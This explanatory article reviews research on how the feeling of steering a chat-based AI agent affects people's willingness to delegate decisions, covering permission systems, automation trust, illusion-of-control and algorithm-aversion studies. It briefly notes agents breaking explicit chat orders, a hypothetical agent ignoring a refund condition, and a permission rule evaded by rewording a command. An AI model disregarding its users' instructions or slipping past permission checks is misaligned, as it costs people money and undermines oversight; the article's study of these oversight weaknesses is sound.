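# How the feeling of steering a conversational AI affects willingness to delegate consequential decisions

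## Feeling in control, having control, and handing over a decision

People direct conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by typing a request, reading the reply and typing a correction. Many of these systems are now also agents, which can act on files, accounts and other software as well as answer. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people come to rely on machines, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. A newer question is whether steering a machine by chat makes people more willing to let it make important decisions. The answer depends on the difference between feeling in control and being in control.

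Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to arrange a trip from Boston to Lisbon for a sister's wedding. The traveller gives the dates in the first message, asks for a morning departure in the second, and rules out an overnight connection in the third. In the fourth, the traveller explains that the ticket must be refundable because the wedding may move. Over five more messages, the traveller changes the seat, luggage, hotel, return date and budget, and the agent produces a new itinerary within seconds of each message. The traveller then writes "Good, book it" in the tenth message and approves a payment of $1,460. The trip meets all the other requests, but the ticket is not refundable.

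Some agents can already do this. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, restaurants and concert tickets. The traveller would have to avoid United Airlines, which has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026).

Perceived control, or felt control, is how far a person believes that their own actions determine an outcome. The traveller's was high because message after message brought a visible change. Actual control is how far the outcome would change if the person acted differently, and it can be large for some features of a booking and nil for others. The fourth message gave the traveller no control over the refund if the agent would have bought the same ticket without it, however clear the wording. But the departure time did change when the traveller asked, and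 the traveller could have stopped the purchase by declining to pay.

The control gap is perceived control minus actual control. It is positive when people feel more in control than they are, as with the refund here. Psychologists call it an "illusion of control" when people expect to influence an outcome more than they can. The gap can also be negative. Someone who has forgotten the spending limit they set on a card years ago has more control over the bill than they feel they have.

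Delegation means letting a system make or carry out a decision that the person could have kept. The traveller delegated the choice of ticket and the payment. A decision is consequential when a mistake would cause significant loss or be hard to reverse, for the person or for others. Buying an expensive, non-refundable ticket is a modest example.

Before paying, the traveller answered a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. This made the traveller a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve what a system does. It did not make the traveller's oversight effective, which requires detecting errors and stopping or correcting them. A person can be present and feel attentive without doing either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this point about agents in general and adds that an agent's user must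 pursue a goal and check the system pursuing it at the same time.

Asking the traveller "how much in control did you feel?" would measure only the feeling of control. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that such perceived agency is at best a stand-in for actual agency. Drawing on earlier work, they say a person's control depends on whether relevant actions are available, how those actions relate to the outcome, and whether the person can predict the outcome and trace its cause. Chat does very well on the first condition, since users can type anything, but less well on the others because of how a language model takes instructions.

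### What a typed message does

The language model is the part of an agent that writes its replies. It produces text a small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text it has so far: the developer's standing instructions, the traveller's messages, its own earlier replies, and the results from the airline's website. Adding "the ticket must be refundable" changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. Developers train models to follow such requests, and the models mostly do, but nothing in the computation guarantees that this request will outweigh a later one for a lower price, or a search result that lists a non-refundable fare first.

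A small test by the travel-industry publication Skift shows how loose this kind of steering is. *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, after testers had connected it to the apps of Booking.com, Expedia and Viator, at first replied that it could not use them. Each app worked after more prompting. Claude used its connected travel apps with little difficulty. The extra messages evidently had an effect, so the testers had some actual control over ChatGPT, but it was less dependable than the control a button gives.

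An agent acts when the model outputs a request to another program, for instance to buy a certain ticket with a certain card. Ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. Enforced permissions apply at that point, so if a rule forbids the purchase, it does not happen, whatever text the model has produced.

Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, where it states that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". The user's prompts affect what the model attempts, but not what Claude Code allows. Claude Code first checks the rules that prohibit an action, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow the action, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower exception.

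According to the same documentation, a user who approves an action can attach a comment, but Claude Code runs the action before passing the comment to the model. A user could easily mistake such a comment for a limit on the action. In the Lisbon case, the model would receive "yes, but make it refundable" only after the ticket was paid for. For the condition to apply, the user has to answer "no" and give it as the reason.

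A person who relies on enforced settings can also have a control gap. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, misses the command if an option is placed between the two words, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. One mode skips permission prompts altogether, and the company recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. Still, a rule blocks every action it matches. Typed instructions do not guarantee this, and in some incidents agents have broken explicit orders given in chat.

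Payment companies have begun to enforce permissions at the moment of purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with something like a fingerprint or face scan. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) covers a live demonstration by Mastercard and three partners, with no public launch date. The user checked a flight and its fare in a chat and approved the specific booking and price. The payment would have stopped if the transaction had differed from what the user approved.

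That safeguard would not have flagged the Lisbon ticket, because the traveller approved a non-refundable fare and the safeguard compares the charge only with that approval, not with the refund condition in message four. The Agent Payments Protocol, a specification for purchases by agents, has a place for such a condition. Its "cart mandate" records the user's approval of one exact basket, while its "intent mandate" is a signed statement of the limits within which an agent may buy, particularly when the user is absent. If the traveller had put the refund condition into an intent mandate, and the payment software had checked it, the condition would have been a limit on the purchase rather than a request in the chat.

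### Trust in automation

The older research on supervising machines is largely about trust, and four works laid most of its foundations.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. With an AI's answers, it means accepting wrong output. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who still have to work with it.

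*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they could lose by it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse. Paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and put the benefits at risk. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time and the operator's self-confidence.

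Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed two failures that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated task, and it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A traveller who approves a fare while answering a colleague's email is in this situation. Automation bias is operators' tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or their own correct judgment. Their model explains both failures through attention.

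*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the earliest and most pessimistic of the four, considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches. Skills decay without use, so the person who must take over in an emergency is out of practice. Even a highly motivated observer can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough, the person who must judge its decisions has "an impossible task". Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony applies to AI agents.

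This work explains how people can rely on a machine more than its performance justifies and why a supervisor may miss its failures, though it explains much less about felt control. Overtrust and a positive control gap look alike, but overtrust is a mistaken belief about the machine, while the control gap comes from a mistaken belief about the effect of one's own actions. The traveller may think the agent is mediocre and still feel safe, believing that another message can fix any mistake. An accurate view of the agent's skill at finding flights would not correct this belief.

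### Three links

The concern that chat leads people to hand over too much depends on three claims: chat makes people feel more in control, feeling in control makes them delegate more, and they feel more in control than they are. Each could be true without the others. People might feel very much in control of a chatbot and still make their own decisions. Or chat might increase felt and actual control equally, in which case people who delegate more would have a good reason to.

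An experiment can show that chat raises felt control only if it offers people the same system with and without a conversational interface and asks them how much influence they had. Comparing a good chatbot with a poor form would confuse the effect of the interface with the effect of the underlying system's quality.

Showing that felt control raises delegation requires a different design, in which the experimenter changes the feeling while keeping the system equally good, then counts the decisions people hand over. Felt control could raise or lower that number, since a person who feels in command of the machine may let it do more, while a person who feels in command of the task may prefer to keep it. Any rise in delegation under chat could also have other causes. Lee and See recount that people respond to computers socially and more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own.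 A friendly exchange could therefore increase trust, and through trust delegation, without felt control playing a part. Convenience could also increase delegation without it.

To show that felt control exceeds actual control, a study needs to measure both on the same scale. A rating of felt control from 1 to 7 cannot be compared directly with a change in outcomes. One workable method is to ask users how often an agent will follow a given instruction, then run the instruction many times and count how often it does. If users expect 95 successes in 100 and the agent succeeds 80 times, they overestimate their control by 15 percentage points. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot rule out that a high rating of felt control is accurate.

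Findings from separate studies need to be combined with care, because the feeling a chat window produces may differ from the one a slider or a veto produces, even if the studies call both "control". Evidence that a slider makes people delegate more therefore only suggests that chat might do the same.

Delegating more is not in itself a mistake. If an agent books better than the traveller does, handing over the booking is a gain, even when an inflated sense of control led to it. Delegation becomes a mistake when the system does worse than the alternative or when its failures go unnoticed. The companies building these systems expect plenty of delegation. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa thinks people will approve most agent purchases themselves at first, while they learn to trust agents. According to Steele, OpenAI wants agents eventually to have more control over purchases.

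The second condition can outweigh the first. For example, the traveller might get 6 bookings in 100 wrong and the agent 3, with each wrong booking costing $400 unless someone spots it in time to cancel. Because the traveller remembers typing in the dates, they spot 5 of their own 6 errors but only 1 of the agent's 3. Unnoticed errors then cost $400 per 100 bookings made by hand and $800 per 100 delegated, although the agent makes half as many errors. The time saved may still be worth the extra $400. We therefore can't judge whether people were right to delegate from a study that reports only how often they did.

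## Lottery tickets and settings that do nothing

A control gap is easiest to measure where people have no actual control. Nobody who buys a ticket in a fair lottery can affect which ticket wins, so any control a buyer feels is an overestimate. This is why psychologists have often studied the illusion of control with lotteries, cards and buttons that do nothing. Their experiments mainly test whether felt control exceeds actual control, and very few let people hand over a decision.

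### Langer's lotteries

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the phenomenon in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) and defined it as an expectation of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She thought it occurs when a game of chance looks like a game of skill, and she tested four features that create this resemblance: choice, familiarity, involvement and competition.

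In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each showing a football player. Twenty-seven buyers picked their own ticket. The seller handed each of the other 26 a ticket matching one that somebody had picked. Before the draw, the seller told the buyers that someone else wanted a ticket and asked what price they would accept. Those who had picked their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. The pickers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

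The pickers may have asked for more without believing their tickets were more likely to win, though. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, give two other possible reasons. The pickers may have liked the player they picked, or they may have expected to deeply regret selling a ticket they had chosen if it won. Matching the tickets across the groups doesn't rule out either reason.

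Another of Langer's experiments, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, is closer to a chat. Some participants received their ticket number piece by piece over successive days, and others received it all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had received their number in pieces, 64% kept their original ticket even though this lowered their chance of winning, compared with 32% of the others. The people who had received their number in pieces were also more confident that their ticket would win.

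Langer tested the effect of competition by having people bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet more against a nervous opponent than against a confident one, although an opponent's nerves can't affect which card is drawn. Another experiment used an unfamiliar game of chance and varied whether people had practised and whether they made the moves themselves or through another person. In all six of her studies, confidence changed as she had predicted.

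A chat with an AI agent has three of Langer's four features and usually lacks the fourth, competition. The user chooses what to ask for and often picks from the options that come back. The medium is ordinary language, which is about as familiar as an interface can be. Involvement grows with each message, as it did over the traveller's ten messages about Lisbon. In a lottery these features have no effect on the outcome, but in a chat they are partly accurate signs of control, because what the user types changes what the agent does.

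### A button and a light

Where control is partly real, someone has to measure it before anyone can say that people overestimate it. Psychologists do this with a simple difference:

control = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if the person does not act)

The result is 1 if the outcome happens every time the person acts and never otherwise, 0 if acting makes no difference, and negative if acting makes the outcome less likely.

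Suppose someone runs the Lisbon booking 100 times with the message "the ticket must be refundable" and 100 times without it. The agent buys a refundable ticket 80 times with the message and 70 times without. The traveller's control over the refund is then 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. If the agent had bought only 5 refundable tickets without the message, control would have been 0.75. A traveller who always sends the message would not notice the difference, because the agent buys a refundable ticket 80% of the time in both cases. Measuring control therefore requires counting how often an agent does something unasked as well as how often it does it when instructed.

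In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, Jenkins and Ward (1965) tested whether people make this comparison. On each trial, participants pressed one of two buttons, then saw a light marked "Score" or one marked "No Score" come on. The experimenters varied how strongly the buttons affected the lights, sometimes giving them no effect at all, and told participants that there might be no connection. Participants' estimates of their control bore almost no relation to their actual control, and instead followed how often the "Score" light came on.

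In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (Alloy and Abramson, 1979), students could press a button or leave it alone, and then judged how much control they had over a light. When pressing affected the light, they judged their control fairly well. When it had no effect, students who were not depressed still reported considerable control if the light came on in three quarters of the trials, or if it won them money. The depressed students mostly did not. This contrast made the paper famous, but Msetfi and colleagues later found that non-depressed people overestimated their control only when the pauses between trials were long.

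Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, found that people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. One explanation is that people who are unsure guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high if they have no control and too low if they have nearly full control. The fact that people overestimate their control in a lottery is therefore weak evidence that they overestimate it in chat, where users often have a good deal of control.

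Misjudging control may matter outside the laboratory, including for people who make costly decisions for a living. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) asked traders at investment banks in London to try to raise a moving line on a screen by pressing three keys, which had no effect on it. Traders who thought they had done well scored lower on risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. The correlation doesn't show that the illusion of control caused these worse results.

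### Timing and prior thought

People also use an event's timing to judge whether they caused it. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argued that people feel they caused an event when they think of it just beforehand, the thought matches what happens, and no other cause is apparent.

In their experiment, a student and an accomplice of the researchers rested their hands on the same computer mouse. They moved a pointer over a picture of many small objects and stopped every half minute or so, while the student heard words through headphones. On some rounds the accomplice forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard its name either before or after the stop. Students felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when the word came one or five seconds before it than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after.

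Chat meets all three conditions well. The user thinks of a change, types it, and within seconds reads a reply that matches it, with no other obvious cause. The developer's standing instructions and the airline's search results also affect the reply, but the user rarely sees them. But Wegner and Wheatley did not study chat or delegation, and they measured whether people felt they had intended one event, which is narrower than a belief about how much they could have changed the outcome.

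### Sliders that shuffle

Social media settings are closer to an AI product than lotteries are. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study in which people adjusted a news feed. One control was a slider for the popularity of posts, which worked in one version and showed posts at random in another. Participants were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. In UC San Diego's *Meet computer scientist Kristen Vaccaro and the science of social media* (2021), Vaccaro compared the finding to an elevator's "Close Door" button and said people were "just as satisfied with the malfunctioning settings as the functioning ones".

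When the feed did not match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. This could sustain an illusion of control for a long time, because a person who thinks "I set it wrong" can explain the failure without doubting the slider. A chat user can likewise blame the wording of a request, then send another message.

The size of the effect on satisfaction is much less certain. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested it again on a larger scale in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). In their study, 762 people from a random sample of American households browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that showed random portions of the feed, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. Afterwards,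 participants rated their satisfaction and how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt in control".

The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, whereas the original study found a difference of about 1 point for the random slider. The team suggests one reason is that the original slider was of some use even though it had no effect on popularity. That study showed only ten posts at a time, so shuffling them also brought up new ones to read.

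The ratings of felt control are more relevant here. Only 28% of the people with the random slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of a high felt-control score from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of the working slider was no larger, although both estimates are imprecise. So people felt only slightly in control, and about equally so whether or not the slider worked as labelled. This is evidence of a small positive gap. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had decided who used the slider, because people who choose to use a control may differ from people who ignore it.

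In a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, people with a slider tended to feel more in control than people without one, even if they never moved it, but they were no more satisfied. The researchers think "I felt in control" may have meant either that people could act or that they had changed the feed. The same ambiguity would affect any survey of chat users. The text box is always there, so a user could truthfully report being able to step in at any time without knowing whether stepping in would work.

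Controls do not always have a placebo effect. In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), Vaccaro also studied appeals, which let users contest a platform's decision to remove their content. Being able to appeal did not make users see the system as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable.

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Doubts about Langer's lottery long predate the work on feeds. Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber (1995) tried four times to reproduce the effect of choosing a ticket and failed each time. They concluded that the effect, if it exists, is "highly volatile". The statistician Andrew Gelman drew attention to their neglected paper in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). A reader of his post objected that a sample of 23 people was too small to settle much.

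Klusowski and colleagues had a large sample, with 10,825 participants across 17 experiments. In the first nine, people either picked or were given a lottery number, a roulette colour or a chocolate. The researchers found no advantage for picking in any of the nine, though they had expected a robust effect. In one lottery, pickers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a 9-point scale and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

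To check whether their measures were too crude to detect an effect, the researchers ran one lottery in which all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning and another in which the chances ranged from 10% to 60%. With equal chances, people who chose their number and people who received one at random both bet 18 cents. With unequal chances, people who could pick the best number bet 25 cents, and those who received one at random bet 20. The measure could therefore detect the increase in confidence when choice gave people real control.

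A difference did appear when the researchers asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, they hid a dollar in one of three identical boxes. People who picked a box put the chance that it held the dollar at 35.6% on average, and people who were given one put it at 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues have an explanation other than Langer's illusion, although the result looks like it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people shown three boxes, 70 think the boxes are equally likely to win. The other 30 each have a favourite, and give it a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. If everyone picks a box, those 30 take their favourites, and the average estimate for a person's own box is about 38%. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, the 30 get their favourites only a third of the time, and the average is about 33%. The pickers look more confident by five percentage points, although picking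 has not changed anyone's estimate of any box.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before they had picked or received a box. In two experiments, 33% and 26% of these people already gave the boxes unequal chances, despite instructions that the chances were equal. Picking revealed this false belief but did not cause or strengthen it. On average, people gave the box they thought most likely a 39.9% chance before picking and 38.4% after in one experiment, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the other.

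Some evidence supports the other side. Wohl and Enzle found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. Much of that result could come from people who already believed in lucky numbers and picked them. Presson and Benassi (1996) pooled earlier experiments on the illusion of control and found a positive average effect, but they noted that few of the experiments had measured perceived control directly. Pooling also does not correct the flaw that Klusowski and colleagues identified if many of the experiments share it.

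Money may also weaken the illusion of control. Dunn and Wilson (1990) found the illusion when people bet small amounts but not larger ones. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, paid people according to their choices and found no illusion, whether people picked the lottery or triggered the draw themselves. These results make it harder to generalize from lottery tickets to consequential decisions, although a large stake in a laboratory is usually only a few dollars.

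Klusowski and colleagues tested only whether choice causes an illusion of control. They left open whether familiarity, involvement or competition can cause one, and involvement is probably the most prominent of these features in chat.

### From lotteries to chat

Giving users a choice is not enough to show that chat creates an illusion of control. A traveller who rules out an overnight connection is choosing between flights that differ, as in the lottery with unequal chances, and has good reason to feel more in control afterwards. If chat raised felt control only in this way, felt control would not exceed actual control.

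The button experiments give a better reason to expect a control gap. If people judge their control by how often things turn out well, a capable agent will make them feel in control whether or not their instructions matter. Suppose a developer improves the agent so that it buys a refundable ticket 79 times in 100 without being asked, up from 70, and still 80 times in 100 when asked. The traveller's control over the refund has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01, but a traveller who always asks sees the same results as before. On this reasoning, the control gap could grow as agents get better. Users would also have little reason to find out, since someone who wants a refundable ticket is unlikely to leave out the request as a test.

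None of this shows that chat makes people feel more in control than another interface would. We also can't learn from lotteries how people respond when their control is real but small.

There is even less evidence on delegation, and it is mixed. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) found in *Misplaced Confidences* that people with finer control over who could see their personal information revealed more of it. This fits the idea that feeling in control makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid, though revealing information is different from delegating a decision. In one of the chocolate experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, 152 people could pick a chocolate or let the experimenters pick one at random. 69% gave up the choice, but they lost nothing by doing so because they had no way to tell the chocolates apart.

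Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009) used a gambling game with 100 players to test whether choice increases risk-taking by creating an illusion of control. Letting players choose their gamble increased their illusion of control, contrary to what Klusowski and colleagues later found, but did not make them take more risk. Handling the gambling device themselves did make them take more risk, but the illusion of control did not explain the increase. If chatting with an agent works like handling the device, people might delegate more after a long exchange simply because they have been busy with it. An experimenter who counted only the decisions they delegated would wrongly attribute the increase to a feeling of control.

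## Forecasts that people may adjust by a few points

In forecasting studies, participants decide whether to make a set of predictions themselves or leave them to a statistical model, so these studies bear more directly on delegation than lottery studies do. In the best-known experiments, researchers varied how much participants could change the model's predictions, to test whether giving people control makes them delegate more. These experiments test the effect of felt control only indirectly, because the researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt they had.

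### Algorithm aversion

Statistical models usually forecast better than people, but people often refuse to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), called this reluctance "algorithm aversion" and found that it grows when people see a model make mistakes.

In one of their five studies, participants played university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. Those who had watched the model chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat their own predictions. The researchers compare this to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake.

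Anyone who uses an AI agent for long will also see it make mistakes, which may put them off delegating to it. The same three researchers suspected that a chance to correct the mistakes would be enough to keep people delegating.

### Ten points, five points or two

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could also use a model that relied on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

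Before starting, most participants had to choose between their own predictions and the model's for all 20 students. When they could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% chose it.

The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Suppose the model put a student at the 60th percentile and a participant thought 75 was more likely. The participant could enter 70 if the limit was 10 points, 65 if it was 5, and only 62 if it was 2. This made almost no difference to how many people chose the model:

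| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment made | Lowest possible average error | Highest possible bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – | 17.5 | $0.20 |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.33 | 15.5 | $0.20 |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.61 | 12.5 | $0.30 |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.00 | 7.5 | $0.40 |

The last two columns follow from the study's payment rule, for a model that is off by exactly 17.5 percentiles on average. An average error of up to 5 percentiles earned 50 cents, and each further 5 percentiles cost 10 cents. Someone who moved every prediction two points in the right direction would therefore still have earned 20 cents, the same as by leaving the model alone. With ten points, perfect adjustments could have doubled the bonus. (Each participant saw a different set of students, so two points would have earned some of them another 10 cents.)

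Cutting the permitted adjustment from ten points to two had no detectable effect on delegation, while going from no adjustment to two points raised it by 21 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people cared about having some control over the forecast rather than about how much they had. They also found that delegation was insensitive to how many predictions people could overrule. With about 200 people in each group, however, the data do not rule out a real drop of up to roughly 12 percentage points between the ten-point and two-point limits. They also did not test limits of 1 or 20 points, where the pattern might not hold.

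The wording of the choice may have contributed. In the first study, the option to use an adjustable model included the phrase "adjusting them up to 10 percentiles if need be", which could suggest that the adjustments would correct the model's errors. Participants did not seem eager to use all the control they had. Those with a two-point limit moved the predictions by 1.33 points on average, and those with a ten-point limit moved them by 5.

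### Giving up control after having some

In the first two studies, people chose a method before trying it. The third, with 818 people, had two rounds of ten predictions. In the first round, the researchers made half the participants use the model's predictions unchanged, let a quarter adjust them by up to 10 points, and let the rest change them freely. People who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the method than people who could not, and they were about equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments had a limit.

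The researchers then told everyone how large their average error had been and let them choose a method for the second round. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had never had control over it. The people who had made adjustments also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Partial control seems to have made them more willing to give up control altogether.

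Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. People who had to use the model unchanged made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how poorly they would have done and may have overrated their own judgment.

Something similar may happen with AI agents. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an AI system for planning work such as assigning time slots. People's comfort with delegating planning tasks to the system rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a 7-point scale after they had repeatedly used and refined it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so they may have grown more comfortable because they saw the system do well rather than because they could correct it.

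### Real control and a better forecaster

Unlike the lottery buyers, these forecasters had real control, and the researchers described it truthfully. Participants had to type out a sentence stating what they could change. Their choices are therefore not evidence of an illusion of control. A person may reasonably prefer a little control to none, and the results don't show that people with a two-point limit believed they could move a prediction by more than two points.

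People who delegated to the model also made more accurate forecasts. In the second round of the third study, people who used only their own predictions were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Those who could adjust it by up to ten points did about as well, at 17.9, while those who could change it freely were off by 20.3. People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the model also outperformed unaided participants in the earlier studies. Limited control helped because it made people more willing to use the model and kept them from changing its predictions very much.

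People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an earlier participant's predictions instead of a model's. Permission to adjust by up to five points raised the share who used the other person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%. A traveller might likewise be more willing to leave a booking to a human travel agent who accepts small changes.

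Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same student task to test whether people's adjustments catch errors. Their 292 participants chose between estimates from a model and estimates from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimates unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them without limit. When they could adjust the estimates, they were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale.

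Participants' adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They helped least where the model's estimates were furthest off. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and their adjustments to the very wrong ones were smaller. They had no information that the model lacked and received no feedback, so they had little chance of telling which estimates were bad.

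This comes closer to a control gap than anything Dietvorst and colleagues found, since people became more confident as their results got worse. But confidence in a prediction differs from a belief about one's influence on it, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to control. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a work session ended it much more confident in their output, though that output was no more valid or complete than other people's.

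### Bike rentals and share prices

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the main experiment with a different task, after publicly registering their plan. Their 280 participants used facts such as the temperature and the time of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. An average hour had 190 rentals, and the model was off by about 80. When people had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

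The researchers also tested whether explaining the model would have a similar effect. Half the participants saw graphs of how each fact, such as the temperature, changed the predicted number of rentals. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people can ignore an explanation if they see no immediate use for it, whereas an adjustment changes the result directly. Only 180 people made this choice, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

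The bike study replicates the effect of letting people adjust a model, but not the finding that the effect is insensitive to how much they can adjust it. Its limit of fifty bikes is about 63% of the model's average error. In the student task, ten points was 57% of the average error and two points only 11%. The bike study's limit is therefore comparable to the most generous one that Dietvorst and colleagues used, and the evidence for the surprising two-point result still comes mainly from their experiments.

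Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar effect with share prices. They offered 157 students in Germany a model whose forecasts were within €15 of the price about 70% of the time. When students could not influence the model, 44% chose it, compared with 69% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to €5.

### Control over the process

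People can also influence a system before it produces an answer, for example by deciding which facts the model should consider. This is a form of "process control", which *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* defines as control over the development of the tool. The paper distinguishes it from "outcome control", the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, such as by adjusting a forecast by two points.

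A third group in the share-price experiment had process control, meaning that students who chose the model could set how much weight it gave to investors' mood, from four levels, but could not change its forecasts afterwards. In this group, 58% chose the model, compared with 44% of those who had no influence. With only about 50 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that influence over a model's inputs reduces algorithm aversion less than influence over its output.

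Another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared process and outcome control in more detail. Choosing which algorithm to train made people more willing to use the model, but changing its inputs did not. Having both process and outcome control worked no better than having one of them, which fits the view that people want some control and care less about how much.

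Researchers who tried to replicate the effect of outcome control on the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific succeeded only in part and reported problems with reproducibility. The effect of being able to adjust a forecast has appeared in studies involving test scores, bikes and share prices, but its size may depend on who takes part.

### When people care more about the result

In these forecasting studies, people had little to weigh against control. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) made people weigh control against a better result. It used conjoint experiments, which present options that differ in several features to measure how much each feature matters.

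In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option had an expected profit of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or made the investment automatically. People preferred options with higher profits and options that gave them the final say, but profit mattered far more. Having control over the algorithm's decision moved their preference towards the algorithm by half a point on a 7-point scale, while a higher profit moved it by 2.4 points.

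The second experiment gave 210 people £1 of real money to invest. Those who had the final say could stop the investment by clicking a button marked "ABORT!". Control now had no statistically significant effect on participants' preference, while profit still had a large one. In the third experiment, 210 people imagined that an expert or an algorithm would pick a date for them. Having control over the algorithm's choice changed their preference by 1.7 points, while raising the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95% changed it by 1.3 points.

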